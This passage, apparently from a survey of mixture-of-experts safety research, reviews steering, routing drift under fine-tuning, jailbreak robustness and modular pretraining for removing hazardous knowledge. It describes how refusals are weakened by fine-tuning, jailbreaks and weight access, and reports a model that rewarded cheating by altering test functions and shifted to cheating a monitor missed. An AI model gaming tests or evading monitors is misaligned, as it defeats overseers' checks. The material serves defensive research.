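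A mask can only bring out safe behaviour that the model has already learned. Te Lintelo and colleagues assume an attacker who can send messages to the model but cannot access its internals. Anyone with access to the weights can use the same method to weaken refusal.

### Changing the residual stream without changing the route

Researchers often steer dense models by adding a vector to the residual stream. They collect activations for two contrasting behaviours, work out a direction that separates them, and add it while the model runs. In an MoE model this has an unintended effect, because the router reads the same stream. If u is the added vector, the logit of expert i changes from wᵢ · x to

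wᵢ · (x + u) = wᵢ · x + wᵢ · u

In the example with logits of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, suppose the steering vector u lowers expert 2's logit by 0.5, raises expert 3's by 0.6 and leaves the others unchanged. Expert 2's logit is now 0.5 and expert 3's is 0.7, so expert 3 runs instead of expert 2. The researchers computed u from activations on the original route, but a different set of experts now processes the steered activation. Zhang and colleagues report that four existing steering methods worked much better on Mixtral with the original routing held fixed.

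Their method, RARE, removes the part of u that affects the router's logits, which is the part in the span of the router's vectors wᵢ. If two experts have w₁ = (1, 0, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1, 0), and u is (0.5, −0.3, 0.8), RARE keeps only (0, 0, 0.8). The logits stay the same because both dot products are then zero. This usually leaves many directions available for steering. Mixtral's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and its router responds to at most eight of them in any layer.

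That protects the routing only in the layer where the edit happens. The edited stream then passes through attention and the experts, which may transform the edit so that it changes the logits of later routers. RARE therefore also runs the model without the edit and stores the routers' inputs. In selected later layers, it compares the edited stream with the stored one and again removes any difference that would change the router logits.

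Zhang and colleagues used RARE to make six models more truthful. They tested it on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, whose answer options include popular misconceptions. On average, the models gave the true answer the highest probability on 58.6% of questions with RARE, up from 41.0% without it. A standard steering method reached 42.2%.

Most of this gain depends on the method used to calculate the vector. RARE reached only 46.5% with the simplest method, which takes the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. The best result came from a method that also accounts for how the activations vary around each average. All versions kept the routing fixed in the same way, so stable routing alone cannot explain the full improvement of 17.6 points.

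The researchers also tried to replace single facts. The models preferred the new, false version in 16.8% of cases before the edit and 96.3% after it. But the edits also affected related facts that should have stayed the same. The models preferred the correct answer for 85.0% of these neighbouring facts before editing and only 22.9% afterwards. Calculating the vector differently raised the latter figure to 39.5%, with nearly the same success on the target facts. Keeping a token on its original route therefore does not prevent an edit from affecting other knowledge, because the experts on that route also process the altered stream for neighbouring facts.

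## What does routing make harder to test and protect?

A test of an MoE model exercises only the experts that the router selects, whereas even a short test of a dense model exercises the whole network. A different prompt or batch, or a round of fine-tuning, can change which experts the router selects.

### More combinations than any test can reach

Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128 experts in each layer. The number of possible selections in one layer is

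128! / (8! · 120!) ≈ 1.43 × 10¹²

or about 1.4 trillion. A test of ten million tokens can reach at most 0.0007% of them. Over all 48 layers there are about 10⁵⁸³ possible paths. Training faces the same problem. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that pretraining needs more exploration to find good combinations when the experts are small and numerous.

Most tokens take a new path through a model's experts. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) counted paths in two models with 16 experts in each of 24 layers, which allows about 10²⁹ paths. Over 7.18 million tokens, one model used 5.1 million different paths and the other 6.3 million, so most paths occurred only once. A new path is therefore not in itself a sign of trouble.

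The figure of 1.4 trillion also overstates the problem because routers don't use all selections equally. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) found small "standing committees" of two to five experts that receive up to 70.5% of the routing weight, whatever the subject. If three of Qwen3's eight places always went to the same three experts, only 235 million selections would be possible, about 6,000 times fewer.

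Other measurements show less concentration. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Bag of Tricks for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, fine-tuned OLMoE in nine ways and found an average routing entropy of 5.69 bits, equivalent to using about 52 of its 64 experts equally. The combinations of experts were narrower, since the entropy of an expert's partners on the same token was 4.76 bits, equivalent to 27 equally frequent partners out of a possible 63.

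Similar selections of experts also tend to compute similar outputs. Two selections that share seven of eight equally weighted experts have seven eighths of the layer's summed output in common, and each selection in Qwen3 has 960 neighbours that differ from it by one expert. But *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) compared the routes that tokens took with alternatives of the same size and similar load, and the alternatives fitted the tokens worse in all 18 comparisons, with errors 1% to 90% larger (median 28%). Testing one selection therefore gives some evidence about its neighbours, but only weak evidence about selections that share few of its experts.

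Rarely used experts can't be ignored either, because a model can still depend on them. When Qiu, Shen and colleagues removed the least-used expert from every layer of their fine-tuned OLMoE models, average accuracy on reasoning and knowledge tests fell by about 4.5 percentage points. In a longer fine-tuning run, the drop in accuracy grew from 2.7 points after the first epoch to 7.9 after the last. These tests did not measure safety.

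Covering every expert and every pair of experts is more attainable than covering every selection. Qwen3 has 8,128 possible pairs per layer, and each token uses 28 of them. Ten million tokens would use each pair about 34,000 times on average, so a tester could list the pairs that rarely occurred and look for prompts that produce them. Covering every pair would still not guarantee safe behaviour, because the same pair can produce different outputs for different tokens.

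### Results that depend on other requests

Servers process requests in batches. In an MoE model, one request can affect the computation of another in the same batch if each expert can accept only a limited number of tokens. This cannot happen in a dense model, as Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*.

In the earlier Switch Transformer example, each expert can process 250 of the batch's 800 tokens. Suppose the router sends expert 1 50 tokens from one request. If it also sends 150 tokens from other requests, expert 1 can process them all. If it sends 230 from other requests, the total is 280 and expert 1 leaves 30 unprocessed, possibly including some from the first request. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers depending on the other requests in the batch, even if the operator has turned off all randomness in word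 choice.

Expert-choice routing has this dependence by design. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts it with token-choice routing, the ordinary top-k kind. When an expert selects from the whole batch, a token with a score of 0.6 may be chosen if most other tokens score lower, but not if enough of them score higher.

To reproduce a result, an evaluator needs the prompt, the model's parameters, the experts' capacity limit and the other requests in the batch. This especially complicates safety tests because evaluators often run hundreds of harmful prompts together. If the router sends these prompts to the same experts, those experts may exceed their capacity in the test but not in ordinary use, where harmful prompts are rare. The test could then make the model look safer or less safe than it is. Yona and colleagues have also shown that sharing capacity across a batch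 can leak information from one user to another.

The best remedy is token-choice routing without a capacity limit. The bias method of Wang and colleagues, which DeepSeek-V4 uses, suits this design. The biases change only during training, so in the finished model the choice of experts for a token depends on that token's own scores. Even then, rounding errors can differ slightly between batch sizes and reverse a near tie between two experts. An evaluator can check for both problems by running the same prompts alone and in several mixed batches, then comparing the routing logs and the answers.

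### Fine-tuning moves harmful requests

Companies often fine-tune a chat model on their own data, and this can weaken its refusals even when the data are harmless. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, propose that in MoE models this happens partly because harmful requests no longer reach the experts that used to handle them safely. They call the change safety routing drift and measure it as

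d = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the router's probability for expert i before fine-tuning and qᵢ the probability afterwards. Take the earlier layer with logits of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, and suppose fine-tuning lowers expert 1's logit to 0.5. Then d is 0.27. The layer still runs experts 1 and 2, but expert 1's weight falls from 0.73 to 0.38. The measure thus registers changes that a log of selected experts would miss.

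Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 5,500 ordinary instructions, and separately on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples. Drift and the share of unsafe answers rose together in both cases, and more steeply with the harmful data. This correlation is weak evidence that one causes the other, because any two quantities that grow during training will correlate.

Their defence, SafeMoE, provides a better test. Before fine-tuning, it records the router's probabilities on the last token of 100 harmful instructions. It then alternates ordinary training with steps that reduce d, averaged over all layers, on these instructions. The method first divides the logits by a temperature τ. With τ = 0.5, expert 1's original probability in the example rises from 0.64 to 0.86, so the penalty concentrates on the experts that the router ranked highest.

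| Model | Fine-tuning data | Unsafe answers before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | summaries, some harmful | 0% | 62% | 5% |
| OLMoE | database queries, some harmful | 0% | 64% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | database queries, some harmful | 0% | 72% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | all harmful | 2% | 84% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | all harmful | 1% | 67% | 4% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | all harmful | 7% | 78% | 8% |

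SafeMoE added about 2% to training time and reduced accuracy on the summaries and database queries by at most about one point. Drift was largest in OLMoE's upper layers, and applying the penalty to only the upper half worked about as well as applying it to all layers.

SafeMoE's penalty keeps the routing logits steady, and because those logits depend on the residual stream, it also keeps part of the stream steady. It may therefore preserve the model's representation of a harmful request, which attention and the experts also use. The penalty's success thus doesn't prove that safety depends on routing alone.

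SafeMoE suits a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data, because the company controls the training procedure. SafeMoE offers no protection once the parameters are public, since anyone who fine-tunes the model can leave out the penalty.

### Safety training can also take a detour

Preserving a model's original routing helps only if the model was already safe. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary safety training can make a model look safe by sending harmful prompts to experts that already refuse, while the experts that produced harmful answers change little.

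In the RASA paper, researchers trained all of OLMoE's parameters to refuse three kinds of jailbreak. They then forced the trained model to use the original model's routing while reading each prompt. They did the same with a model trained with RASA, their own method.

| OLMoE version | Harmless answers, own routing | Harmless answers, original routing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10–47% | – |
| All parameters trained | 99–100% | 54–61% |
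| RASA | 100% | 94–96% |

The fully trained model was still safer than the original when it used the old routing, so training had repaired some of the experts or other parameters. But much of its safety depended on the new routes. Testing only the new routes would not have revealed this, which is an example of the coverage problem.

The comparison somewhat favours RASA, because full training had changed the routing five to nine times as much as RASA had. Restoring the old routes therefore disturbed the fully trained model much more. Forcing equally large but arbitrary routing changes on both models would show how much of the drop comes from the disturbance itself.

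RASA uses pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request, one plain and one inside a jailbreak. It keeps only pairs where the model refuses the plain prompt but answers the jailbroken one. It then looks for experts that run more often on the jailbreaks, much as the studies of safety experts do. With the router frozen, RASA trains only these experts, about 10–15% of those in each layer, to refuse. Then it freezes the experts and trains the router to route the jailbroken prompt like the plain one. It alternates between these two training steps.

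Liang and colleagues also tested whether the choice of experts matters. Resetting the repaired experts to their original parameters lowered the share of harmless answers from 100% to 31%, while resetting an equal number of randomly chosen experts lowered it only to 92%. Copying the repaired experts into the original model raised the share from 10% to 74%. This is stronger evidence for RASA than the routing test, because the random control resets the same number of experts.

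Still, the repair is fairly specific to the jailbreaks used in training. Qwen3 versions trained on one kind of jailbreak gave harmless answers to other kinds in only 0–50% of cases. Training on all three kinds raised this to 100% for each, but also raised refusals of harmless questions from 5% to 24%. Full training led to even more of these refusals (50–97%). When an automated attacker adapted its messages over several turns, even an extended version of RASA kept only 45–55% of conversations harmless.

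### Putting safety in the experts that always run

No change of route can bypass the shared experts, so *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) gives them extra safety training. It freezes the model's existing weights and adds small trainable matrices, equal to 0.06–0.25% of the model's parameters, to the shared experts. It trains these matrices on about 41,000 pairs of answers to make the safer answer in each pair more likely. A variant, SEAL++, also penalises changes to neurons that already respond differently to harmful prompts.

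The researchers did not find that shared experts were especially rich in such neurons. Their density was 63–89% of that in routed experts, so the argument for SEAL rests on the fact that shared experts always run. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each model complied with, before and after SEAL:

| Model | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | After harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
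| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% → 15.6% | 66.4% → 57.5% | 86.9% → 74.3% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3% → 8.5% | 70.1% → 46.8% | 94.1% → 86.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% → 2.4% | 53.6% → 33.8% | 77.8% → 48.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% → 1.1% | 31.9% → 24.0% | 53.2% → 47.1% |

SEAL works well on plain requests but much less well on jailbreaks. The last column shows results after the researchers fine-tuned each model on 300 harmful examples. The protected models still complied with about half to nearly nine tenths of harmful prompts, except Qwen3.5 with SEAL++, which complied with 33.8%. Rerouting cannot bypass an expert that always runs, but fine-tuning can still change its parameters. The results look far worse than SafeMoE's mainly because SEAL was tested on a harder task, in which the attacker controls the fine-tuning.

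General ability fell only slightly, by at most 1.4 points on an average of five benchmarks. But SEAL made Qwen3.5 less safe in some tests. When the researchers disabled safety-related neurons in its routed experts, SEAL raised compliance from 5.9% to 13.2% for plain harmful requests and from 38.2% to 49.1% for jailbreaks. Qwen3.5's shared expert has only 512 neurons, about a tenth as many as Qwen1.5-MoE's, and Meng and colleagues suspect that most of the model's safety lies in its routed experts.

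They also tried spreading the training over both types of expert in Qwen1.5-MoE:

| Experts trained | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 66.4% |
| Three routed experts | 22.2% | 66.0% |
| Shared experts (SEAL++) | 13.1% | 56.5% |
| Both | 8.2% | 61.8% |

Training both types of expert helped with plain requests but did worse on jailbreaks than training the shared experts alone. With the safety-related neurons disabled in both types, training both left compliance with plain requests at 4.8%. The paper's abstract attributes this figure to combining SEAL with a "router-level defense", but the experiment trained the experts and not the router. The paper's discussion leaves testing SEAL with router-hardening defences to future work.

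### Do design choices change measured safety?

SafeMoE, RASA and SEAL all require special training data. Qiu, Shen and colleagues tested a simpler approach, freezing different parts of the model during fine-tuning. They froze the router, the experts or nothing in each half of fine-tuning, which gives nine schedules. The training data were general instructions and answers that people had written or selected. Three automatic tools then rated the models' answers to three sets of risky prompts.

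OLMoE gave the least harmful and most truthful answers when the researchers trained the whole model for the first half of the training run and froze the router for the second half. Freezing the experts in the second half made harmful answers more likely. Freezing the router late also gave good results on reasoning and load balance, so a developer would lose little by trying it.

However, the schedules differed little. Harm scores on the three sets averaged 1.14, 1.32 and 1.21, and the schedules mostly stayed within about a tenth of a point of these averages. The scores combine tools with different scales, so it is hard to say how many harmful answers a tenth of a point represents. DeepSeekMoE had low harm scores before and after fine-tuning, so the researchers based their safety conclusions on OLMoE alone.

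The result also only partly fits the theory of routing drift. If drift were the main danger, freezing the router from the start should protect the model at least as well as freezing it halfway through, but it did not. One possible reason is that freezing the router doesn't fix the routes, because its input, the residual stream, keeps changing as the rest of the model learns. Another is that this fine-tuning was meant to improve the model's answers, so some changes in routing may have been useful.

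The benchmark compares only these freezing schedules for safety. It does not test whether more experts, sparser routing or a shared expert would make a model safer, although it compares several such designs for reasoning and efficiency.

It is also unclear whether MoE models are more fragile than dense ones. Harmful fine-tuning weakens refusals in dense models too, and the safety experiments on SafeMoE, RASA, SEAL and freezing schedules used only MoE models. A fair comparison would take a dense model and an MoE model with the same pretraining data and safety training, fine-tune both on the same harmful examples, and measure how many examples it takes before each stops refusing.

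## Can a capability be confined to a removable module during pretraining?

To delete an ordinary MoE model's knowledge of virology, a developer first has to find it, and it is probably spread over many experts as well as attention and the other shared parts. Several research groups avoid this search by deciding before training where the knowledge should go. They restrict which parameters can learn from text on a chosen subject, so that what the model learns about it is stored in a known part. Deleting that part should then remove the knowledge.

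Data filtering, the natural comparison, leaves the virology texts out of the training data. A model trained without them has little hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover. Unlearning, which modifies a trained model to remove specified knowledge, takes less compute than training on filtered data, but a little fine-tuning often brings the knowledge back.

Filtering depends on good labels, though. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Using it would remove more than 8% of the training data. A stricter threshold would save harmless text but let more hazardous documents through, and the model would learn from them. Filtering also produces only one version of the model, so a developer who wants to offer virology capabilities to vetted researchers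 and withhold them from everyone else has to train two models.

### Masking the backward pass

Each training step has a forward pass, which computes a prediction, and a backward pass, which carries out backpropagation. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the forward pass alone and multiply the signals in the backward pass by a mask, which the developer chooses for each piece of data. If node v of the network feeds the nodes u, the routed gradient of the loss L is

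∂̃L/∂̃v = Σ α(v,u) · ∂̃L/∂̃u · ∂u/∂v, summing over the nodes u

With every α equal to 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. An α of 0 blocks learning along that connection. In code, the method replaces an activation a with

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where m is the mask and stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The two terms always add up to a, so the prediction doesn't change. If m is 0, however, nothing behind this activation learns from the text through it.

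A simple example is a network with a core and a removable module, each with one weight for general text and one for virology. A general text is the input (1, 0), a virology text is (0, 1), and the correct output is 1 for both. The network's prediction is the sum of the two parts' outputs. All weights start at zero, and after each batch, each part that is allowed to learn adds 0.5 × error × input to its weights.

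| | Core, ordinary training | Module, ordinary training | Core, routed | Module, routed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one general batch | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) |
| After one virology batch | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) |

Deleting the module after ordinary training would remove half of what the network had learned about each kind of text, whereas deleting it after routed training removes everything the network learned about virology and leaves the general weight intact. The separation is less clean with real text, because a virology paper also contains a lot of ordinary English, and the module learns some of that too.

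Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and redraws them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the second half. A separate decoder that saw only the second half could redraw 5 to 9, but drew almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

They then routed a single word in a 303-million-parameter language model. When the next token was "California", the gradients in layers 6 to 18 could pass through only one coordinate of the residual stream. After training, that coordinate aligned most closely with the model's output vector for "California", but "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also ranked near the top, although the researchers had not routed them. Adding a number to this coordinate made the model write about California.

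### Why unlabelled text can settle in the module too

Words like "Sacramento" ended up in the same place because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once labelled examples have trained the module, it leaves the core less to learn from similar text. In the two-part example, suppose the next batch is an unlabelled virology text, so both parts can learn from it. The module already predicts 0.5, which leaves an error of 0.5, and the core's virology weight rises by 0.25. Without the module, the error would have been 1 and the weight would have risen by 0.5. If the module already predicted 0.9, the weight would rise by only 0.05.

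Absorption requires the module to run on unlabelled text. DEMix, an earlier design with a separate expert for each subject, runs only the expert that matches the text's subject label. Unlabelled virology text would go to the general expert, which would have to learn the virology in full.

The researchers tested this on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They tried to remove what the model learned from stories that mention trees, forests or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. They added extra neurons to some layers, routed the labelled target stories to them, deleted the neurons after training, and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage. When some target stories had no label, gradient routing removed more of the target knowledge than filtering the labelled stories out of the training data. With complete labels, filtering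 was the most robust to retraining on 64 target stories. Gradient routing did no better than RMU, a standard unlearning method, after the researchers adjusted for the general damage that routing caused. That damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

A larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, came closer to the intended use. The researchers routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "PCR" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They measured the effect on biology texts that accompany WMDP, a four-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

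| Increase in loss | Biology texts | Ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|
| Right after deletion | 1.69 | 1.94 |
| After repair on web text and retraining on two biology texts | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The effect of deletion became specific to biology only after the repair. The remaining increase of 0.18 in loss corresponds to a rise of about 20% in perplexity. The increase was still 0.17 when the researchers left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens. But a model could still know a good deal of virology after a 20% rise in perplexity.

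The last experiment used a small mixture of two experts to control a grid-world agent that should walk to a diamond and avoid a ghost. Episodes with a known outcome trained only the matching expert. With labels for 5% of episodes, the diamond expert alone worked about as well as other training methods with six times as many labels.

### Selective Gradient Masking

Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at activations in a few layers. Shilov and colleagues point out that this also changes the gradients that reach earlier layers, which disrupts training, and still lets the target text alter the matrices that write a layer's output. Their variant, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), computes all gradients as usual and then sets those of the protected parameters to zero. It applies to every layer and sorts the training text into three groups:

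| Text | Forward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | whole model | designated part only |
| Labelled as other subjects | designated part set to zero | all the others |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | whole model | all |

The second row prepares the model to work without the designated part, which the developer sets to zero after training.

The main test removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons were designated for biology. Wikipedia's own classifier supplied the labels, and biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. For comparison, a weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

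The researchers converted each model's loss into a computation penalty. A penalty of 40% means that an ordinary, unfiltered model would have reached the same loss with 40% less computation. The penalty should be high for biology and low elsewhere.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
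| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The filtered models have negative penalties for general knowledge because they used the freed computation to train on more general text. (The paper gives SGTM's general-knowledge penalty as 6% in some places.) Shilov and colleagues emphasise that SGTM had the highest loss on biology at any given loss on the other subjects. SGTM's advantage is less clear in the finished models, because the weak filter removed nearly as much biology and did far less damage to neighbouring subjects. The researchers concede that filtering might be practical in this setting, but argue that loss is only a proxy for ability and that a frontier model could learn something dangerous from the few documents a filter misses.

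One experiment tested the effect of labeling errors in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to be removed. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the model saw 144 million Spanish tokens without any masking. After the module was deleted, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is the second number as a share of the first, or 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every text that the filter misses. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

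But Spanish is much easier to tell apart from English than biology is from medicine. The leakage figure may also be too low, because deleting parameters can make the right words so improbable that the loss overstates how much capability the model has lost. The researchers corrected for this in their other tests by training a small adjustment to the output probabilities, but not when they measured leakage.

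They also looked for absorption directly. With all masks switched off, Spanish text produced much larger relative updates in the designated part than in the rest of the model, and English text did the reverse, as absorption predicts. However, the remaining parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size alone cannot explain why so little Spanish leaked into them.

To see how fast biology returned, the researchers fine-tuned each Wikipedia model on an even mixture of biology and other text until it matched the unfiltered model on biology:

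| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning after training) | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the attacker needed two thirds as many to fully restore the knowledge. Part of SGTM's small lead over the weak filter came from its weaker general knowledge. SGTM and a filtered model whose training was stopped early to match SGTM's general loss recovered in about the same number of steps. SGTM improved faster at first, which suggests that some of the biology was only superficially removed.

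In principle, one SGTM run gives the developer two models, a full one before deletion and a restricted one after it. But in the standard setting, the full model was also poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%. Looser masks cut this to 30%, while the penalty after deletion was still 88%. To serve users of both models well, the developer therefore has to compromise on how strictly the masks separate biology from everything else.

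### GRAM: one core and several modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed their method for this purpose. Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM) adds several small feed-forward modules to each layer of a dense transformer, one for each sensitive subject. The ordinary feed-forward part serves as the core and always runs. The output is

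h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the core, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and each mᵢ is either 0 or 1.

GRAM has no learned router, and the mᵢ do not depend on the token, although the formula resembles that of an MoE layer. During training, a person's labels for the data determine which module runs, and therefore what each module holds. In use, the operator switches modules on or off according to what a user may access. EMO's pools of experts, by contrast, form without labels.

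The training rule has two cases:

| Batch | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| General text | the core, and with probability p_cr one random module | everything that runs |
| Text on subject i | the core and module i | module i always; the core and other shared parameters with probability p_as |

The first probability, p_cr, helps the core learn to work both with and without modules. In a small model trained on children's stories, setting p_cr to 0 made the core markedly worse with a module switched on, and setting it to 1 made the core markedly worse without one. Raising the second probability, p_as, improves quality but weakens isolation. If it is 0, only the module learns from the sensitive text, and if it is 1, the core learns from all of it.

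In the main experiment on real data, p_as was 0.5, and the researchers sampled virology three times as often as usual. The core and the other shared parameters therefore learned from the equivalent of one and a half passes through the virology text. The model still lost its knowledge of virology without the module, which suggests that GRAM relies heavily on absorption. The module runs on every virology batch and reduces the error before the core learns from it. Roland and colleagues favour absorption as an explanation for some of their results but have not confirmed it.

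### Five models from one training run

Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training after which that model reached the same loss:

compute ratio = steps the ordinary model needs for this loss / steps it needs for its own final loss

A score of 1 means the model is as good as the ordinary one. A model not trained on the subject still scores well above 0, because it learns grammar and common words from general text.

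In their first test, they treated four of the 48 topics in a collection of children's stories as sensitive, including alien encounters and bygone eras. This gave five capability profiles, one with the core alone and four that each add one topic. They compared one GRAM model of about 26 million parameters with five separately filtered models. In the table, "after fine-tuning" means after trying to restore the removed topics by training on 128 passages from each. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a trained model maximally uncertain about the target text.

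| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Five filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM was within 0.02 of filtering on every measure. DEMix also has a module for each subject but no large shared core, so each module had to learn the language from its own small share of the text.

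The more realistic test used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each module had 49 million parameters. GRAM's performance was again close to that of filtering on general text, the kept subjects and the removed subjects. Fine-tuning on 0.5 million tokens of a removed subject mostly reversed MaxEnt's unlearning, but GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did. This attack was far weaker than the one on SGTM, which used up to 92 million tokens, and the researchers expect that more data would partly restore the removed knowledge.

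Switching on all four modules did not reduce the model's performance on any of the subjects, although it had never been trained with all of them on. An operator could therefore offer any of 16 combinations. Producing the same set by filtering the training data would take 16 training runs.

The computation needed to train GRAM doesn't grow with the number of profiles. For five profiles, filtering took five times as much. With one module switched on, GRAM uses at most 10% more feed-forward parameters than the ordinary model, but the server has to store all four modules.

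A simpler method did almost as well in the 800-million-parameter test. It trains the core on filtered text, freezes it, and then trains a small adapter for each subject. The adapters interfered with one another when several were active at once, while GRAM's modules did not. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues for a related approach, in which a developer filters out dual-use text first and trains it back in later. It argues that the developer could do this at reasonable cost, while an adversary would still find it expensive.

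Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and tested the profile that keeps only virology. GRAM performed much like filtering at every size. With both methods, performance on the removed subjects fell further behind an ordinary model's as size increased, and fine-tuning recovered less of the lost performance. The researchers suspect that large models' performance on a subject depends more on specialised text, which general text cannot replace. They ran the two largest sizes only once. GRAM scored unexpectedly well on virology at 5 billion parameters because of a change in training, not because of scale. The researchers had changed how they combined gradients within a training step and had not reduced the oversampling of sensitive text to match.

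### Missing labels, related knowledge and public weights

Labels have to exist before training starts, so if developers recognise a capability as dangerous only afterwards, there is no module to delete. The labels don't have to be complete, though. When Roland and colleagues left out half the labels while training a model with 400 million parameters, the removed subjects had a compute ratio of 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. General performance was slightly lower with GRAM (0.96 against 0.99).

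In that test, however, the unlabelled half resembled the labelled half. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as a lab protocol written as casual forum posts, and the module may not absorb the capability from that text if it has learned nothing similar. The Wikipedia experiment is more reassuring on this point because its errors came from a real classifier.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested systematic blind spots, though for behaviour learned after pretraining. They rewarded Qwen3-8B for code that passed a test function, but the model could cheat by altering the test. A monitor detected only one kind of cheating. When they penalised the cheating the monitor flagged, the model switched to another kind in about 26% of attempts. When the flagged attempts instead trained only a removable adapter,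 deleting the adapter reduced cheating of all kinds to nearly zero. But undetected kinds never became common during that training, so there was little undetected cheating for the adapter to learn. In six toy tasks with a much smaller model, the method combined with a penalty on flagged attempts did suppress undetected cheating.

Related knowledge is a harder problem because, as Cloud and colleagues note, general biology includes much of what someone would need to build a biological weapon. A model without a virology module could still work out some of the answers from genetics, chemistry and medicine. Removing those subjects too would make it useless to many legitimate users. Cloud and colleagues say gradient routing may offer a better trade-off than filtering, but they don't claim it avoids the trade-off. Roland and colleagues say it may be impossible for any method to separate capabilities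 cleanly when they overlap substantially. An attacker can also paste the missing information into the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable to this as filtering.

Anyone with the complete weights can switch the modules on, so access control by module works only while the developer runs the model and keeps the weights secure. For open-weight releases, Roland and colleagues propose deleting the sensitive modules first. The method in *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) doesn't allow this, because it leaves the knowledge in the shared weights and trains the model to use it only when the server adds a special marker at the start of the answer. Someone with the weights could add the marker too.

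After deletion, an attacker has to teach the model the subject again, and SGTM and GRAM make this about as hard as filtering does. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) made it harder still by filtering medical text out of pretraining and also regularly updating the model to make it worse at predicting such text. Restoring the knowledge in a one-billion-parameter model then took more than 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. But a developer who also wants to offer medical knowledge to vetted users would need a second model or a way to add the knowledge back.

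None of the language models in these experiments was a mixture-of-experts model, and the largest had 5 billion parameters in pretraining. Roland and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text, and they don't know whether the separation would survive the training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small for meaningful scores on tests such as WMDP. A developer would still have to check whether a model without its virology module fails at the tasks that make virology dangerous.

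## Can knowledge be moved into removable experts after pretraining?

SGTM and GRAM require their modules to be in place before training starts, so a developer can't use them on a finished model that already contains virology knowledge. The developer can try unlearning instead, but knowledge that seems to have been removed often comes back.

### Why RMU's effect does not last

The standard example is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the test that most later studies use to measure hazardous knowledge. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) counts 3,668 questions in the current version, of which 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

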